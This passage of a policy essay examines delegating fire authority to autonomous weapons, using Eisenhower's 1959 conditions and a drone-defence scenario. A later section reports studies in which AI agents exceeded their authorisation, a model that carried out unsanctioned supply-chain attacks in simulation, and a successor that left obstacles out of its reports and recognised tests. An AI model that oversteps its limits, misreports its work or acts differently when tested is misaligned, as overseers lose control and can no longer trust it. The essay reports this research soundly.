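- **7 January 2027:** send Trump the department's choice of commander.
- **1 October 2027:** reach initial operational capability.

West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress doesn't legislate, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". In context, this means authority to buy equipment and manage personnel, not to fire. The command is still a proposal. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create it under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander and some of its budget powers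 may need legislation.

The project could still push authority downwards indirectly. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* describes an October letter in which West and Strasiser said they wanted regional commanders to choose their own mix of autonomous systems. If many more units carry these weapons, someone in each unit will need authority to switch them on, and a senior officer will find it harder to approve every use.

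Officials have also been speeding up approvals of weapons that shoot down drones. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 10 November that Hegseth had corrected his new guidance on buying and fielding them. In an announcement carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the Pentagon told approving officials to treat delay as an operational risk and to complete most legal reviews within 10 days. Anyone who refuses a request must give written reasons. The policy gets the weapons to crews sooner without changing the rules on operational use, so it gives crews no new permission to fire.

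### Congress and the UN talks

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the 2027 defence act that would make the senior reviews a legal requirement. According to Liang, the draft also specifies more of what "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses in one place. The draft would go beyond Section 1638, the 2024 provision on AI and nuclear safeguards, by banning the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

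For conventional weapons, however, the committee did not ask for a person to approve each engagement. A supervisor who can step in would satisfy the draft's requirements. The draft also encourages the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It relies on the operational testing office, whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds. Under the House version, the Pentagon would only have to update its directive and consider many of the same issues.

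Neither text was law in November. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported that the House had passed its bill 216 to 212, while the Senate had failed to open debate on its own bill. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise, which Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* also described as unfinished. If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, and Senator Jack Reed, whose bill supplied much of the Senate text, is in line to chair the committee that would start again.

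International talks have moved more slowly. In September 2026, governments meeting under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on basic elements of a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*. They scheduled a review conference on next steps for 16 to 20 November. Agreeing on a definition does not by itself restrict any weapons, and a single government can block a new rule because the convention works by consensus.

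A drone strike in Ukraine shows why autonomous weapons are hard to define. On 6 July a Russian drone hit a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Investigators examined the wreckage and concluded that operators had directed the drone to the station, where its software appeared to have picked the exact target, probably propane tanks. The software's choice of the tanks seems to fit the Red Cross's definition of an autonomous weapon, which is close to the Pentagon's. But under the Pentagon's directive, a lawyer could argue that the operators had selected a "specific target group" by choosing the station. If that argument held, the drone would be semi-autonomous, and an American version would not need senior review.

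## The 1959 conditions applied to an autonomous weapon

Suppose that 40 attack drones fly towards an air base at 50 metres a second, and the base's radar detects them 5 kilometres away, 100 seconds before they arrive. Suppose also that the base's rules require a person to approve each target, and that the one operator on duty needs 10 seconds to check each drone. He can check 10 drones in that time, and the other 30 arrive unchecked.

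### What to do about the other 30 drones

The base could put more operators on duty. Four could check all 40 drones, but they would approve the last ones just as the drones arrived. Adding a fifth operator would leave the weapon 20 seconds to fire. Staffing five posts around the clock in eight-hour shifts takes 15 people a day, and a raid of 80 drones would need twice as many.

Earlier detection would also work. If the radar found the drones at 20 kilometres, one operator would have 400 seconds, enough for all 40. But a radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so a drone's echo is 256 times weaker at 20 kilometres than at 5. A second radar 15 kilometres out would avoid that problem on the side it covered, but it would need a guard.

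The operator could instead approve targets in groups. If software sorts the drones into four groups by position and course, he can approve those in 40 seconds and spend the remaining 60 on the six drones that look most unusual. But a friendly drone on its way home could be grouped with the attackers, and grouping doesn't work if the drones come singly from every side.

Pranay Vaddi, a former National Security Council official, describes approval of targets as a group on a far larger scale in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. A president might approve one option in a war plan, and autonomous weapons already in the region would then attack its targets without his separate approval for each one. Vaddi says no American nuclear delivery system works this way now.

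Letting a junior officer approve targets helps this base least. If the operator first had to spend 30 seconds telephoning the base commander, he could check only seven drones, and giving him the authority brings the number back to 10. This saves the time spent asking permission, but the base mainly lacks time to look at targets.

Automatic fire removes the operator's delay, so the gun's speed becomes the limit. To hit 40 drones in 100 seconds, it has to hit one every 2.5 seconds. A gun that needs five seconds for each drone will stop 20 at most, and the base needs more guns to stop the rest.

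| Remedy | Drones a person checks individually | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| One operator | 10 | Nothing new |
| Four operators | 40 | Four trained people on watch at all hours |
| Detection at 20 km | 40 | A forward radar or a much more sensitive one |
| Approval in four groups | 6 | Drones that arrive in groups |
| Authority for the operator | 10 instead of 7 | Good judgement at a low rank |
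| Automatic fire | None | A fast gun and reliable identification |

### The base commander's order

If the commander chooses automatic fire, he can copy Eisenhower's conditions one by one. His order might read:

1. **Attack.** The gun may fire automatically at a raid of at least five uncrewed aircraft that fly towards the base below 300 metres and send no friendly identification code.
2. **Superiors.** On detecting a raid, the system alerts the duty officer and regional headquarters and waits 20 seconds for either to order it to hold fire.
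3. **Targets and place.** It fires only at aircraft within 4 kilometres, never towards the town to the south, and at most 60 times.
4. **Level.** Only the duty officer, a captain or above, may switch the mode on, and he may not pass that authority to anyone else.
5. **Lapse.** The mode switches off after one hour unless he renews it.
6. **Briefing.** The base commander briefs every duty officer in person.

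A buried cable connects the duty officer to the gun, while headquarters is 100 kilometres away and depends on radio. An enemy can jam radio with noise and can sometimes imitate the real signal with a false one.

Software can apply the definition of attack more consistently than a frightened crew can. It measures number, height and direction the same way every time, whereas a man on the Vincennes reported a climbing airliner as descending. But the 1959 definition also included the attackers' "evident intention", which radar cannot measure, and the order uses a count of five aircraft instead. That count rules out firing at a hobbyist's single drone, much as Eisenhower ruled out the single submarine in a harbour, but it also rules out firing at one large drone full of explosives. Somebody has to judge in advance whether it would be worse to fire at a harmless drone or to let an armed one through.

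Jamming can make friendly aircraft look hostile, because a drone whose code doesn't get through looks the same as one that has no code. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told each commander to make sure that his authority was "not assumed through accident or misinformation", and software can help with that. A transmitter on the base's control tower could send the friendly code continuously. If the gun's receiver lost that signal, a missing code would not show that a drone was hostile, and the system should go back to requiring the operator's approval to fire. This check would detect a jammer near the base but not one near the friendly drones.

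It is easy to program the gun to alert superiors and wait 20 seconds, but the wait uses a fifth of the available time, so the gun must then hit a drone every two seconds. Waiting for headquarters' opinion is worthwhile only if headquarters knows something the base doesn't, such as the flight plans of friendly drones. The instructions for the Strategic Air Command reserved retaliation for the president on the assumption that he would know about as much of the attack as the Defense Department did. If headquarters sees only the base's own radar picture, it can't correct that picture.

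Here an enemy can exploit either rule for lost contact by jamming the radio. If the gun may fire when headquarters is silent, as in this order, jamming removes headquarters' veto. If the gun must hold fire, jamming stops it from defending the base. The first rule is tolerable here because the duty officer can still stop the gun by cable. Neither rule is safe for a weapon that searches for targets 50 kilometres from its operator, because it has no cable.

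The limits on targets and place suit software best, since a boundary can be written as coordinates and a limit of 60 shots is a number. Someone still has to judge what that number should be. The 1957 draft told commanders to use no more weapons than necessary, and an officer can reassess what is necessary during a fight, while a fixed limit stays the same. Jamming matters less for a fixed gun whose position has been surveyed than for an interceptor that steers by satellite. A false satellite signal could send an interceptor over the town while its own coordinates still showed it inside the boundary. The Iranian radar that was misaligned by 107 degrees in 2020 shows that a map can be wrong even without enemy interference.

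A program can require a captain's code before the gun switches on, but it can't verify that the captain typed it. A sergeant who knows the code has the captain's authority in practice. Software can also pass authority to a neighbouring unit, which Eisenhower had no reason to consider. If the gun shares its targets over a network, a nearby battery under a looser order might fire at them. Jamming matters most if a distant computer must confirm the code, because a jammer can then keep the gun switched off.

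Software has its clearest advantage on the lapse condition. Feaver and Geers point out that authority should return to civilians once contact is restored, but that taking it back during a fast-moving crisis would be hard. A timer ends the permission on schedule without a radio, whereas recalling interceptors in flight requires one. The one-hour limit still depends on the officer who renews it, because renewing it out of habit makes the permission effectively permanent.

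### Briefing a general and testing a program

Eisenhower told Gates that he could not overemphasize "the need for the utmost discretion and understanding" in using the authority. A briefing explains an order's purpose, which helps an officer handle a case the order doesn't list. A commander who had heard why Eisenhower struck out the submarine example might have applied the same reasoning to a stray aircraft. Nobody can brief the gun's program in this way. The base commander can brief his duty officers, but an army with hundreds of such guns would have thousands of duty officers, too many for a president or defense secretary to meet.

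But engineers can test a program far more often than anyone could test a general. If a system makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, its true error rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. In 2003, Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft per 20,000 flights. To show that the gun does better, engineers would need about 60,000 trials without a mistake, which is practical in simulation but not with real aircraft. The result would also hold only for conditions like those in the trials. It would be little evidence of how the gun would perform under a new kind of jamming, and engineers should repeat the trials after a major software change.

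### Smaller mistakes, and more of them

A mistake by a drone gun might destroy a friendly drone or, at worst, an aircraft full of people, which is far less harm than a mistaken nuclear strike would do. Investigators can also study each mistake and change the rules. No commander ever used the 1959 authority, so nobody found out whether its wording would have worked.

The harm per mistake is low, but the total harm also depends on the number of uses. If 500 such guns each had 40 friendly aircraft pass every day, there would be 20,000 passes a day. At Patriot's error rate, guns left in automatic mode all day would together fire on one friendly aircraft a day. If each gun were in that mode for only one hour a day, they would fire on about one every 24 days. The lapse clause can therefore prevent as many mistakes as making the software 24 times more accurate.

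Five hundred guns running copies of one program would all misread the same event in the same way, which Eisenhower's handful of commanders probably would not have done. An enemy who found a way to fool one gun could use it against all of them that night. But a correction can reach every copy in a day, whereas changing a general's habits takes longer and may not work. Whether the harm from copying outweighs the benefit depends largely on whether the enemy, who has a strong reason to look for a flaw, finds it first.

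### Whether AI agents stay within their limits

The gun's program follows fixed rules, but an AI agent built on a language model chooses its own steps. In 2026, several groups tested whether such agents stay within their authority.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, gave agents 286 tasks from office work, travel, finance and other fields. In their opening example, an agent is supposed to suggest which emails a user could delete, but deletes some itself. Agents based on four recent models did something the user had not authorized in 19.2 percent of 6,864 runs. More reasoning effort made almost no difference, and the agents did not clearly hold back when overstepping would cause direct harm.

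Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for the rest. This seems to support Eisenhower's rule about trying to reach a superior, but it is only an association. Some tasks may have made the limits easier to see, leading agents both to ask more and to overstep less.

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, with a shortcut outside the limits and a slower route inside them. The most capable of the 13 models exceeded the limits in 43 to 61 percent of runs. Most violations involved collecting data the task didn't call for, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 also continued past the intended time in about 20 percent of tasks, which a lapse clause is meant to prevent.

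These rates don't measure how often agents overstep in ordinary work, because the tasks were designed to provoke it. Some violations may also have been hard to avoid. At least one run completed 86 percent of the tasks without overstepping, but people who checked a sample of 20 judged the permitted route workable in only 70 percent.

In that study, the models that finished more tasks also overstepped more. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), a small pilot study of simulated hacking jobs, found no such consistent pattern, and one of the stronger models kept to its limits much better than a weaker one. Its tasks stated the limits plainly but made the goal impossible to reach without breaking them. Every model sometimes broke them, so vague instructions can't be the whole explanation.

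Britain's AI Security Institute saw something similar when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These attacks plant malicious code in software that other people rely on. Some went ahead even though the instructions prohibited anything they didn't list. The model's reasoning sometimes identified a step as outside the limits but justified it as harmless or not explicitly forbidden. The institute ran the tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and it cautioned that the model may have behaved differently because it recognized a simulation.

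On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes a trade-off behind the decision, in which the model had become less likely to give up on a hard task but also less likely to ask permission before continuing.

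OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The company probably hadn't solved the problem. Its safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates the new model about level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. The new model also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. Software's main advantage over a general is that engineers can test it repeatedly, and this weakens that advantage because they learn little from tests if the system behaves differently in them.

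None of these percentages applies to the drone gun. Its program can only fire or hold fire, and it has no mailbox to search or plain-language instruction to reinterpret. It is more likely to fail as Patriot did with the Tornado, by misclassifying an aircraft while following its rules exactly.

The evidence becomes relevant if a language model directs the guns, for example by dividing targets among several bases. The Pentagon's planned network of agents for battle management could eventually include this work. Such a model might count two sightings of the same three drones as a raid of six, or leave a doubtful shot out of its report. The safest design would keep the boundary, the shot limit and the timer in simple software that the model can't change.

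### Whether the commander should sign

The best argument for signing the order is that refusing would leave 30 drones unchecked and a shelter full of people exposed. An operator who has to approve a target every two seconds isn't judging anything, so requiring his approval protects nobody. The commander can decide calmly beforehand, with a lawyer present, and the program will keep to his limits under fire better than a tired crew would. His order is also far narrower than Eisenhower's, because it covers only equipment, close to his own base, for an hour at a time. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official who appears with Vaddi in ChinaTalk, thinks rejecting fully autonomous weapons outright is probably not militarily viable.

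The best argument against signing is that the commander lacks time because nobody paid for a forward radar or four more operators, and once automatic fire is in place there will be less pressure to buy the radar. Eisenhower delegated for a day when the president might be dead, but this commander is alive and a short walk from the gun. Feaver and Geers observe that pre-delegation is essentially free compared with building communications that can survive anything, and automatic fire is cheap in the same way.

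An enemy will also study the order's limits. He can send drones four at a time to stay below the threshold, or send 60 cheap decoys to use up the shots. He can jam the identification signal just as the base's own drones return. An officer might notice one of these tricks the second time, but the program will respond the same way until somebody rewrites it. Commanders would have good reasons to loosen the limits after each attack that got through, and after several changes the order might cover aircraft that nobody meant to include.

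If the commander can ground his own drones and close the airspace, he should probably sign, because almost nothing harmless could then meet the definition of an attack. If friendly aircraft are returning or a civil airport is nearby, approval by group is the better choice. The operator would still have a minute to look at the six most unusual objects on his screen, but a raid whose attackers came one at a time from every direction would probably get through.
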